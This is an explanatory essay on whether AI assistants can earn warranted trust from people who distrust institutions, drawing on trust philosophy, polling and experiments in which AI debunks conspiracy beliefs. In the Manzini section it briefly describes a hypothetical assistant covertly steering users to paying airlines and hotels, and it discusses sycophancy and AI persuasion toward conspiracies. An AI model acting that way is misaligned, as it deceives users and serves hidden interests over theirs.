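# Can AI Assistants Earn Warranted Trust from People Who Distrust Mainstream Institutions?

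## What warranted trust, institutional distrust and correction mean

AI assistants are chatbots built on large language models, programs that write replies to whatever a person types. Many people now ask them about health, politics and the news. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reported on its polling dashboard in July 2026 that 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Some users distrust the governments, health agencies, universities and press that would once have answered their questions. It is an open question whether an assistant can correct such a person's false beliefs without flattery or condescension. Whether it would deserve the trust it gained by doing so is a separate and harder question.

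A parent whose child is due for the measles vaccine may expect health agencies to play down the harms of vaccines, believe that this vaccine causes autism, and ask an assistant about it before the appointment. The vaccine does not cause autism. In Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics said there have been more than 40 good studies since 1998, with over 5.6 million participants in seven countries, and that none supports a link.

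Referring the parent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, no longer works. On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced its page on autism and vaccines with one that calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". FactCheck.org, in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, judged the new page misleading. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported that by August 2026 the administration was carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, which the president had publicly blamed for a rise in autism, although the health secretary's own research had yet to produce evidence of a connection. The agency that the parent distrusts now lends some support to the parent's false belief, so a good answer has to rely on the studies themselves.

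### Trust, reliance and warrant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing trust from reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it fails, but someone who trusted a person can feel betrayed, or at least let down. Philosophers disagree about what else trust requires (goodwill is one candidate, self-interest another), but they largely agree that trusting means accepting some vulnerability, and that people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. A parent may trust a pediatrician to treat an ear infection and still doubt that the same pediatrician is honest about vaccines.

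On this account, it is not obvious that anyone can trust software, which has no goodwill to withdraw. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) offers a practical way around this difficulty. People attribute intentions to AI systems whether or not the systems have any, so "reliance" alone describes their attitude poorly. The paper says that a person trusts an AI model when they perceive it as able to keep to some "contract", meaning any explicit or implied commitment, and accept vulnerability to what it does. In the parent's case, the contract might be to give an accurate account of what researchers know about this vaccine, including whatever is awkward for its manufacturers. Trust also requires the person to see some risk, so a user who idly quizzes an assistant on something they already know is not trusting it.

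Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so warranted trust would fall if someone made the system worse at keeping its contract. They give the example of a polished interface. Good interfaces and accurate models often occur together, since both cost money, but a user who trusts a model for its polish would go on trusting it after its predictions deteriorated. That user's trust is unwarranted even while the model is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows a looser usage, in which trust is warranted if it rests on good evidence or is simply placed in a trustworthy party. The causal definition fits better here because the parent could very easily trust a trustworthy party by accident.

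If the parent trusts the assistant because it is not the government, that reason would be just as strong if the assistant were worse at medicine. The same is true of trust based on the assistant's warmth, or on its having agreed with the parent about something else. Trust in an assistant's owner is harder to classify. Axios' *Global trust data finds our shared reality is collapsing* (2026) describes avid users of Elon Musk's platform X who believe that the mainstream media lie on purpose, and who rely on Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, to sort fact from fiction. If these users really trust Musk, Jacovi and colleagues would count this as indirect trust between people, to which they think their notion of warrant does not properly apply.

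Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways trustworthiness can produce trust in a layperson, and compare both to how patients judge doctors. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, because the patient can see that the reasoning is of the right kind, or a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Both are difficult with the parent. Visible reasoning produces trust only if it matches what the person already regards as good reasoning, and a parent who suspects that agencies steer vaccine research may not consider the studies respectable. A track record helps only if the parent trusts whoever compiled it.

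Persuading someone is different from earning their trust. The parent might look up two of the studies the assistant mentions, find that they hold up, and drop the belief without thinking any better of the assistant. The parent might also come to trust the assistant but keep the belief. An experiment that finds people believe a false claim less has measured persuasion, but that result alone doesn't show that their trust grew, let alone that it was warranted.

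Distrust can also be warranted. Jacovi and colleagues call it warranted when the system's untrustworthiness causes it, and they consider such distrust useful because it keeps people from depending on a system where it fails. Their definition concerns AI models, but it applies well enough to institutions. Someone who began to doubt the CDC's vaccine pages because of the November 2025 revision has responded to a real decline in reliability, and an assistant would do harm by trying to talk this person out of the doubt.

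### Who distrusts which institutions

*Institutional distrust* is a standing expectation that bodies such as governments, health agencies, universities or the press are dishonest, biased or incompetent. Surveys measure it only roughly. In Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026), the share of adults with high confidence in an institution averaged 27% across the 14 institutions Gallup has asked about every year since 1993, one point above the record low. Many of the remaining 73% say they have "some" confidence, so they are not all distrustful. Congress stood at 9%, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026). In October, Jones (2026) reported in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* that trust in the federal government's handling of domestic and international problems had reached record lows, as had trust in each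 of its three branches. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, found that a third of Americans trust the press, a small rise from the year before that came mainly from Republicans.

Institutional distrust crosses political camps. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 1,036 adults how much they trust information from federal agencies. Democrats trusted it more than Republicans did in 2024, but now trust it less. *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*, a poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026), shows an even steeper fall among Democrats. The table adds Gallup's media figures, as reported in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026).

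| What people were asked about | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from federal agencies (at least moderate trust), 2024 to 2026 | 26% to 49% | 72% to 41% | AP-NORC |
| CDC health recommendations, 2025 to 2026 | 63% to 67% | 92% to 34% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health |
| Mass media, 2025 to 2026 | 8% to 22% | 51% to 50% | Fischer |

Much of this distrust depends on which party holds the White House. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) tracks the pattern over three presidential terms. Republicans' mistrust of government information rose under Biden and fell once Trump returned, while Democrats' mistrust fell and then rose. Independents grew more mistrustful under Biden and have stayed that way. Vaccines are the exception, because about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and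 independents alike have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about vaccine recommendations and safety. The parent could therefore belong to any of these groups.

Poll results on trust depend a good deal on how the question is worded. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health found Republicans about twice as likely as Democrats to trust the CDC's health recommendations. Weeks earlier, KFF (2026), in its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, had asked specifically about reliable vaccine information and found more trust among Democrats, by 55% to 43%. Some Republicans may trust the agency's new leadership in general but still doubt the agency on vaccines, though neither poll can confirm this.

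Different groups also distrust different institutions. In Gallup's data, Republicans have far more confidence than Democrats in the police, the military and organised religion, while Democrats have more in higher education, newspapers and television news. An assistant that cites a university and a newspaper is therefore relying on sources that many Republicans already distrust. Distrust extends to the makers of assistants. Confidence in large technology companies fell to 20%, a new low, and 41% of Americans have very little or none. In AP-NORC's survey, about half doubt that what AI tells them is reliable.

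Trust in institutions is less volatile outside the United States, but it is not high. In the OECD's 2026 survey of 33 member countries, which did not include the United States, 40% of people reported high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% reported low or no trust. Trust in the police, courts and civil service was higher. People who felt they had a say in politics were 47 percentage points more likely to trust their government than people who did not. A 28-country survey by the public relations firm Edelman, reported by Axios, found that over five years trust had shifted from government leaders and major news organisations to neighbours, family, friends and coworkers. KFF likewise finds that Americans of every political leaning trust their own doctor most for health information. So people who thoroughly distrust agencies often still trust particular people.

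### Distrust, conspiracy belief and plain error

A *conspiracy belief* holds that powerful actors secretly caused or hid an important event. The parent shows institutional distrust if they think officials are careless and too close to vaccine manufacturers, but holds a conspiracy belief if they think officials know the vaccine causes autism and have hidden the proof. Someone else might have neither attitude and still falsely believe that the vaccine causes autism, because they read it on the CDC's new page and trusted the CDC.

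People can distrust a health agency and still be right about vaccines. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's poll, only 34% of Democrats trusted the CDC's recommendations, yet 96% called childhood vaccines safe. Most experiments on correction, however, recruited people because they held a conspiracy belief or some other misconception, not because they distrusted institutions. The two populations overlap only partly, so a result from one does not automatically hold for the other.

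For most of the false health claims that KFF has tested, few adults answer "definitely true", and at least half answer "probably true" or "probably false". People who frequently use AI tools for health information are more likely than others to lean towards believing several false vaccine claims. This correlation may exist only because people with doubts go looking for answers.

### Correction and how it can fail

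*Debunking* a claim means giving evidence against it after a person has encountered it. In a *debunking dialogue*, an AI model does this in conversation by responding to the person's own reasons. For example, if the parent mentions a nephew who stopped talking soon after the injection, the model addresses that case and explains what the timing can and cannot show. *Prebunking* means warning people about a false claim, or about a misleading technique such as citing fake experts, before they encounter it.

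A correction may fail because the speaker has low *source credibility*, meaning the audience doesn't see the speaker as expert or honest. It may also produce a *backfire effect*, leaving the parent more convinced of the autism claim than before. An assistant can also fail through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate, for instance by telling the parent that the worry is well founded. It shows *false balance* if it presents the autism claim and the studies against it as equal sides of a debate. It shows *condescension* if it treats the parent as foolish or in need of moral instruction and doesn't answer the parent's actual reasons.

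### How to read the results

Researchers commonly ask people to rate a belief from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), with 50 for complete uncertainty, both before and after a treatment such as a debunking dialogue. People selected for extreme ratings tend to give milder ones the second time even without the treatment, so the change in the treated group does not by itself show the treatment's effect. Researchers therefore compare it with the change in a *control group*, whose members do not get the treatment and often chat with the same AI about something unrelated.

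Suppose average belief in the autism claim falls from 80 to 66 among people who discuss it with an AI, and from 80 to 78 among people who discuss gardening. The effect is 14 − 2 = 12 points. A researcher could also report this as a 15% reduction from the starting level of 80. If the groups still differ by 9 points two months later, *persistence* is 9/12, or 75%.

Researchers usually compare results from studies that use different scales with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary around their average. If ratings in the invented experiment have a standard deviation of 24 points, d is 12/24 = 0.5. As a rule of thumb, the psychologist Jacob Cohen called 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the treated group end up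 below the control group's average, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing. But d also depends on which standard deviation is used. People's *changes* often vary less than their ratings do, and if the changes had a standard deviation of 15, the same 12 points would give a d of 0.8.

An average also doesn't show whose ratings changed. A 12-point drop could mean that everyone shifted a little, to a rating of about 66 that still leans towards the false claim, or that one person in five dropped by 60 points and the rest did not change. To find out who responds, researchers look for *moderators*, characteristics that make a treatment work better or worse for some people. Institutional distrust can be tested as a moderator only in experiments that measured it before the conversation began.

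## Four answers to the question

Researchers' expectations of debunking dialogues depend on why they think people hold false beliefs. Some think that people who hold them have rarely seen good evidence against them. Others think that people judge evidence by who offers it, so an assistant will change minds only while it seems neutral. Several philosophers object that changing someone's mind is not the same as deserving their trust, or that people who distrust an institution often have good grounds. Most of these philosophers wrote before AI assistants were widely used, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to the parent with the vaccine appointment.

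### Evidence is enough

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes the usual view that conspiracy believers reason towards conclusions they already want, distrust official sources, and explain away whatever contradicts the theory. Some researchers think such beliefs mainly signal loyalty to a group and were never attempts to get at the truth. Earlier experiments seemed to support this discouraging picture, because corrections usually had modest effects that often shrank or vanished among highly committed believers.

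Costello and colleagues suspect that the corrections were at fault. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People revise a belief when they meet evidence that is *diagnostic*, meaning much more likely if the belief is false than if it is true, and that bears on their own reasons for holding it.
2. Believers seldom meet such evidence. They hold different theories for different reasons, and even a well-informed human debunker knows only a fraction of the relevant facts.
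3. A language model has expert-level knowledge of a very wide range of subjects and can answer each person's reasons as they give them.
4. An AI can therefore correct many beliefs that looked immune to correction, and it does so mainly through what it tells people, not through what they take it to be.

The first premise comes from Bayesian accounts of belief, in which a person multiplies the odds they give a claim by how likely the new evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose the parent is 80% sure that the vaccine causes autism, which is odds of 4 to 1. The parent then learns that a large study found no link, and thinks this result was 90% likely if the vaccine does not cause autism but only 9% likely if it does. The odds fall to 4 × 0.09/0.9, or 0.4 to 1, and the parent is now about 29% sure. A leaflet that just calls vaccines safe has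 no such effect, because the parent expected health agencies to print one whether or not the vaccine causes autism, so someone who ignores the leaflet may still be quite responsive to evidence.

This view depends less on AI than it appears to. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. They contrast their explanation with two others: that people defer to AI because machines seem objective, or that they become less defensive because the conversation is patient and friendly. In their experiments, removing facts and reasoned argument weakened the effect far more than any other change. They conclude that conspiracy beliefs may persist because people rarely hear the relevant counterevidence in a suitable form.

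If they are right, the parent's low opinion of the CDC need not matter much, since an assistant can leave the agency out and explain how the studies worked. But they studied people with conspiracy beliefs, and the moderators they report include trust in AI but not trust in institutions. Also, much of what an assistant offers as evidence is testimony, which a reader can accept only by trusting its source. Anyone can weigh one argument in their transcripts, that a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years, without trusting the speaker. Another argument cites the National Institute of Standards and Technology as reporting that steel reached temperatures of up to 1,000°C. To accept this, a reader has to trust the AI to report the institute correctly and trust the institute, which is a US government agency, to have measured honestly.

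### The source decides

Researchers on source credibility have long held that people weigh testimony by their opinion of the speaker, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Carl Hovland's experiments in the early 1950s. The political scientists DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) apply it to chatbots in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They start from the finding that people discount information from a source they consider politically motivated or opposed to their own side. They add that chatbots were only weakly associated with party conflict when the experiments in which AI persuaded people took place. Most people in their control group still had no strong opinion about chatbots' political leanings.

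They think that period is ending. President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and has issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and Elon Musk blames left-wing training data. Prominent Democrats have objected that AI may reproduce biases against particular groups. AI companies and their executives are giving more money to political campaigns, and left-wing organisers have started a movement to boycott ChatGPT. If people discount sources they see as hostile, and more of them come to see AI assistants that way, then existing experiments overstate how well AI will correct beliefs in future.

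There are two explanations of how the discounting works. A person may use the speaker's reputation as a shortcut and stop paying attention instead of assessing the arguments. Or the suggestion that the speaker belongs to the other side may trigger party loyalty, so that the person pays close attention in order to find objections. Psychologists call this second process *motivated reasoning*, in which people examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence because they want to defend a conclusion or an identity. The difference matters for an assistant because better arguments might lead someone who is arguing back to concede a point, but would be wasted on someone who has stopped listening.

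"The source decides" is a stronger claim than DiGiuseppe and Robison make. They treat perceived neutrality as one influence alongside personalisation and the amount of information, and in their experiment a warning that ChatGPT was biased against the respondent's party reduced persuasion by only 28%. The stronger claim would be that the facts persuade only because people regard the machine as impartial. Some research suggests that people see machines as more objective than humans. But Costello and colleagues cite equally well-documented findings that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's, so an assistant may lose whatever credibility it has after a conspicuous error.

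People who distrust institutions may distrust an assistant because of what it learned from, even if they don't think it favours a political party. Language models learn from text that includes newspapers, academic papers and government publications. A parent who believes that agencies and universities mislead the public about vaccines might at first welcome the assistant as an outsider, then object on realising that it learned medicine from those same institutions. The objection would be fair, since the assistant's account of the studies does come from the people who carried them out and published them.

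### Persuasion is not warranted trust

Even if the conversation leads the parent to stop believing that the vaccine causes autism, the philosopher Onora O'Neill would still want to know whether the parent had good reason to believe the assistant. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the common wish for more trust "a stupid aim". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff would have been better off trusting him less.

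In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill observes that trust benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed, although misplaced trust can be very useful to swindlers. Mistrust can be misplaced too, and her example is the parents in Germany and Britain who refused the measles vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. Trust is well placed when the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Surveys of how much people trust them can't establish that they are. O'Neill compares inferring trustworthiness from such surveys to claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. People should therefore want to trust those who are trustworthy and not those who aren't. Anyone who hopes to be trusted has to be trustworthy first and then supply evidence of it that others can use.

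On this argument, getting users to trust an assistant more is not an achievement in itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that language models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories as well as to give them up, and a person might trust the assistant more after either conversation.

O'Neill is also wary of what people tell pollsters. She says most people, if asked whether they trust greengrocers, would sensibly reply "To do what?" In her BBC lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) points out that people who profess to distrust an industry often go on buying its products when they could easily avoid them. The same may be true of AI, which many Americans consult and many say they doubt. But O'Neill accepts that actions show little about trust when people have no alternative, so using an assistant is weak evidence of trust if someone has no doctor to ask.

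Much of O'Neill's work concerns what counts as usable evidence. As British institutions published more about themselves, people reported less trust in them, and she doubts that further disclosure would help. It can bury readers in material they cannot assess. She writes that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance", and she recalls that Socrates refused to write his philosophy down because a reader cannot question a text. An assistant can answer questions, but asking it whether it is sure only produces more testimony from the same source. O'Neill wants people to be able to trace a claim to its source and check it, as the parent does by opening two of the cited studies. She also thinks that a party can give good evidence of its trustworthiness by making itself vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back unwanted socks without asking why. The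 equivalent for an AI company is not obvious, though accepting some liability for harmful medical advice would come close.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, take up AI directly in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They argue that a user trusts two parties, the assistant and the company behind it, and needs both competence and *alignment* from each. By alignment they mean a fit with the user's own values and interests. In the parent's case this comes to four conditions:

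- The assistant can give an accurate account of the vaccine research.
- It serves the parent's interests when it does so, and does not, for instance, shade the answer to keep the parent using it.
- The company has the skill to build an assistant that can do the job.
- The company also has the skill, the motives and the commitments to build one that serves the parent.

An assistant could meet the first condition and fail the second. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of their assistant as a trusted friend while it steers them towards airlines and hotels that have paid to be recommended. Users have little chance of noticing, because the company knows far more than they do about what the system is built to optimise. Human-like behaviour makes this worse because it tends to inspire trust, and may even lead users to trust an assistant that is unreliable.

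Manzini and colleagues write about "justified" trust. They recognise that trust might be justified because the trusted party really is trustworthy, but they concentrate on whether it is reasonable given the user's evidence. This differs slightly from "warranted" trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it. If a company published convincing but fabricated test results for its assistant, a parent who relied on them would have justified trust in the evidential sense, but it would not be warranted, because the assistant's actual trustworthiness played no part in producing it.

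Manzini and colleagues propose giving users suitable evidence through safeguards in the design of assistants, in the practices of companies, and in outside governance by bodies that act as "custodians of public trust". They regard such evidence as a signal rather than proof. But a regulator's approval will not reassure a person who distrusts regulators. O'Neill makes the general point that openness is unlikely to increase trust unless people already trust those who sort and assess the information. Manzini and colleagues expect distrust of assistants to be concentrated in particular groups, such as older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off. If the assistants are in fact good, those groups will miss the benefits.

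### Distrust may be reasonable

The philosopher Maya Goldenberg began writing about vaccine hesitancy believing that hesitant people were missing some scientific evidence. She came to conclude instead "that vaccine hesitancy is a problem of poor public trust," as Pielke quotes her in *Vaccine Hesitancy and the War on Science*. In *Public Misunderstanding of Science?* (2016), she had already disputed the assumption that the public resists vaccines out of ignorance. That assumption made the problem look hopeless when efforts to inform people kept failing.

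*Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg* (de Melo-Martín, 2021), a sympathetic review of the resulting book, follows its argument chapter by chapter. Hesitant parents have some misconceptions, but these do not explain their hesitancy. Health officials weigh a vaccine's benefits and harms across a whole population and consider rare adverse reactions acceptable. Parents want to know whether the vaccine is safe for their own child. When officials treat that worry as a failure to understand the science, they do not answer the parents' question. Because officials present a policy as if it followed from the science alone, people who disagree with the values behind it have little choice but to attack the science.

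Parents also have grounds for doubt. Goldenberg, in *Vaccine Hesitancy*, points to vaccine studies that drug companies paid for, and to past and present discrimination in health care. De Melo-Martín mentions the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, but stresses that racism in medicine is not confined to such historical events. Dissenters like Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor who claimed to have found a link between the measles vaccine and autism, then gain a following because they take parents' concerns seriously while officials ridicule those concerns. Goldenberg concludes from this that good science on vaccine safety is not enough, and that institutions have to remove the causes of warranted mistrust through relationships, transparency and justice.

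This is a serious challenge to anyone who expects an assistant to solve the problem, because an assistant that persuades the parent by explaining the studies doesn't change the health agency. But an assistant might do part of what de Melo-Martín says Goldenberg asks of health professionals. It can discuss the parent's worries about their own child, including family history and rare reactions, for as long as the parent likes.

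Polling gives some reason to doubt that distrust follows an institution's record as closely as Goldenberg's argument requires. Federal agencies did change after 2024, but Republicans' and Democrats' trust moved in opposite directions, which has more to do with who was president than with how both groups judged the agencies' conduct. Goldenberg's argument is stronger for groups whose distrust comes from how doctors and hospitals have treated them.

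Neil Levy, another philosopher, also used to attribute false beliefs to irrationality, but changed his mind during the pandemic lockdowns. *Bad Beliefs* (Levy 2022) examines beliefs, such as the rejection of climate science, that conflict with those of the relevant experts even though the evidence or the experts' view is widely available. Levy argues that people who hold such beliefs typically reason much as everyone else does.

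Levy says that no one can check more than a small part of what they believe, and that scientists are in the same position outside their own specialism. People therefore have to defer to others. They choose whom to defer to by using *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence and the people offering it are, rather than about the disputed question itself. They give more weight to a speaker who appears to be an expert, to several sources that agree, and to people who seem to share their values. Levy considers all this rational, but it goes wrong when the cues become misleading, for instance because someone without expertise can easily look like an expert. He compares the believer to a tourist who correctly reads a map from the tourist office but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

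Such suspicions can greatly change the result of the parent's calculation. Suppose the parent thinks there is an even chance that vaccine researchers would report "no link" whatever they found. The report then had a 95% chance of appearing if the vaccine is harmless (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and a 54.5% chance if it is not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09). Without this suspicion, the study would have lowered the parent's estimate of the chance that the vaccine is harmful from 80% to 29%. With it, the estimate falls only to about 70%. If the parent puts the chance of a predetermined result at 90%, the estimate falls only to about 79%. The parent calculates correctly in each case, so a researcher who saw only that the estimate had barely moved could not tell motivated reasoning from sound reasoning based on a mistaken suspicion.

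Levy wants to improve the *epistemic environment*, meaning the people, institutions and messages from which everyone learns. He calls this *epistemic engineering* and gives the example of making it harder for people without expertise to pass as experts. He acknowledges that it can look like manipulation, at least compared with giving people reasons, which is more respectful. Someone would also have to do the engineering, and a government that tried to decide who may look like an expert would confirm some people's worst suspicions.

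Levy and Goldenberg both reject the idea that hesitant people are ignorant or irrational, but they disagree about what the distrust responds to. Goldenberg thinks it is partly a response to what institutions have done, so an institution that behaved better would give people less reason to distrust it. Distrust of this kind is warranted in the causal sense that Jacovi and colleagues use. Levy's tourist, however, has no complaint against the city. Similarly, people might reasonably distrust an entirely reliable health agency because misleading cues surround it. Their distrust would be rational but not warranted, and better conduct by the agency would not end it unless the cues also changed. Levy takes the relevant authorities to be those widely recognised as best placed to answer a question, whereas Goldenberg, on de Melo-Martín's account, thinks the public is right to ask who counts as an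 expert and whose values the experts bring.

Simpson and Handfield (2025) favour Levy's remedy of improving the information environment, but they object to his premise that it is rational to defer to supposed authorities without question simply because they have expert status. Their objection matters for AI because, if unquestioning deference were rational whenever a source looked expert, a fluent and knowledgeable assistant would qualify almost automatically. It would then be hard to explain what a user who trusted it blindly had done wrong.

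### Which answers are compatible

O'Neill and Costello can both be right, because O'Neill asks what makes trust deserved and Costello asks what changes beliefs. Their answers also support each other up to a point. If a debunking dialogue works by giving people arguments they can assess, the parent is doing some of the active inquiry that O'Neill recommends, but only when they actually assess the arguments. If they take the assistant's word for a study's results, a change in belief that seems to come from facts depends on their trust in the assistant.

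Costello and colleagues disagree with the source-credibility researchers mostly about how much the source matters. Neither side's findings rule out that facts account for most of the persuasion while the speaker's reputation strengthens or weakens it somewhat. The two sides conflict outright only if Costello and colleagues insist that the source is irrelevant or the source-credibility researchers insist that it is decisive.

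The public information campaigns that Goldenberg criticises repeat general assurances, which Costello and colleagues would also expect to fail. Her criticism therefore contradicts their position less directly than it seems to, though both concern a supposed lack of information. Goldenberg and Costello also measure success differently. A parent could give up the autism claim, as Costello hopes, and still refuse the vaccine because they distrust the people who recommend it. Costello's position conflicts more deeply with Levy's. Levy accepts that better information would probably improve people's beliefs somewhat, but he denies that it should be the main remedy. If short conversations full of evidence regularly changed the minds of people who strongly distrust institutions, that would count against his view.

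Goldenberg and O'Neill agree that institutions should focus on being trustworthy and let trust follow. O'Neill's remark about the measles vaccine is consistent with Goldenberg's defense of parents, though it may sound like a rebuke to them, as long as we consider trust in each particular matter separately. For example, a parent may be right to doubt a health agency but still be wrong to doubt the vaccine.

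### Where the answers disagree about the facts

Evidence can settle some of these disagreements, or at least narrow them. They come down to seven questions.

1. **Do conversations with AI change firmly held false beliefs?** Costello and colleagues expect large changes even among committed believers, provided the AI offers specific evidence. Goldenberg and Levy give reasons to expect much smaller ones where the belief rests on distrust of the people who produced the evidence.
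2. **Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?** If evidence does the work, a human with the same facts should persuade about as well, and people who distrust AI should still change their minds. If DiGiuseppe and Robison are right, the effect should shrink as people come to see an assistant as partisan.
3. **Do corrections backfire?** Motivated reasoning could leave people surer than before, because they answer a challenge by thinking up new arguments for their side. A reasoner of Levy's kind could also become surer, but only if they thought officials were *more* likely to deny a link when there was one. Suspicion that officials would deny it in any case merely weakens the evidence.
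4. **How long do corrected beliefs last?** A belief that someone changed after weighing evidence should outlast one they changed to be agreeable. Levy's account suggests a further risk, since the person goes back to the same misleading surroundings.
5. **Does warning people in advance work better?** If false beliefs survive for want of specific counterevidence, a general lesson about misleading techniques should help less than an answer to the particular claim. Levy expects only limited gains from training individuals to reason better.
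6. **Can an assistant disagree without flattering or talking down?** Costello and colleagues think that rapport adds little. Goldenberg thinks that people need to see others take their values and worries seriously, and Levy's point that people favour speakers who share their values suggests why an agreeable assistant could win trust it had not earned.
7. **Would the trust be warranted?** The answer depends on how accurate and honest assistants actually are, on what their makers want from users, and on whether users would notice and trust them less if either got worse.

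## Do conversations with AI change firmly held false beliefs?

Before 2024, psychologists had little success in talking people out of conspiracy beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 273 results that found an average effect of about 0.16 standard deviations, which is small by Cohen's rule of thumb. But much of that research either tried to make people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general or argued against a particular theory with people who might never have believed it. Costello and colleagues instead recruited people who already believed a theory, and had an AI model respond to their own reasons for believing it.

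### The 2024 experiments and their correction

Most later experiments copy their procedure. A participant, usually an American adult taking a paid online survey, describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and then the evidence or experiences that convinced them. An AI model condenses this into a single statement, and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis excludes people who name no conspiracy theory or rate theirs below 50. The survey software randomly assigns participants to discuss their theory with the model or to join a control group. In 2024 the control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats make better pets than dogs. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated their statement again.

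Before each conversation, the researchers gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the participant's reasons and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to drop the belief. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI. If the parent with the vaccine appointment had taken part, the model would have had the information about the nephew from the start and could have addressed it first.

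Belief fell by about 20% among people who discussed their theory and hardly changed in the control group. In June 2026, however, *Science*, the journal that published the article, issued an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two errors. The article and the published analysis code used different rules for screening out participants, and a mistake in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported the problems to the journal a month earlier, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, and Costello said none of the findings would change.

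On 29 September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The release links to the original article but not to a correction notice, so it is unclear whether *Science* has finished its evaluation. In the original manuscript, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. These figures and the more detailed results in the next two paragraphs predate the correction, so they are best taken as approximate.

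Despite the 20% reduction, most people still did not lean towards thinking their theory false. In the first experiment, 27% of those who heard the counterarguments ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 common types of theory, including theories about the COVID-19 pandemic (12 points) and about fraud in the 2020 presidential election (11 points). It was only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world.

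A model that could talk people out of true beliefs as well as false ones would be dangerous. About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on human subjects. The model did not reduce their belief in it, though they were too few to support a firm conclusion. Costello and colleagues also had a professional fact-checker examine 128 of the model's claims from a sample of the conversations, and the checker rated 127 true and one misleading.

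### Which parts of the conversation matter

The 2024 experiments compared a long, courteous, well-informed argument with a chat about something else, so they could not show which of the argument's features changed people's minds. *Just the Facts*, by the same researchers, reports two experiments that removed these features one at a time. The first used GPT-4 and had no control group because it was designed to compare versions of the conversation with one another. The second used GPT-5.2 and included a control group. Participants in both began with an average rating of just over 80.

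| Version | What was different | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing: the model argued against the belief with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| No facts | The model tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |
| Inform only | The model gave facts and counterarguments but did not set out to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
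| Concise | The model kept its replies as short as it could | 137 | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Disclosed intent | Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Baseline | Nothing | 336 | 14.6 |
| Single message | One message written for the participant replaced the conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
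| Control | The conversation was about an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

The second experiment is also the best reason not to worry too much about the errors in the 2024 dataset, because it used new participants. Belief fell 13.1 points more in the baseline conversation than in the control group, after adjusting for people's starting ratings. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23% of the baseline group ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. More people abandoned the baseline conversation (5%) than the control conversation (2%), which could exaggerate the effect if the most stubborn believers were the ones who left. When the researchers assumed that nobody who left would have changed their mind, the effect was still 12.5 points.

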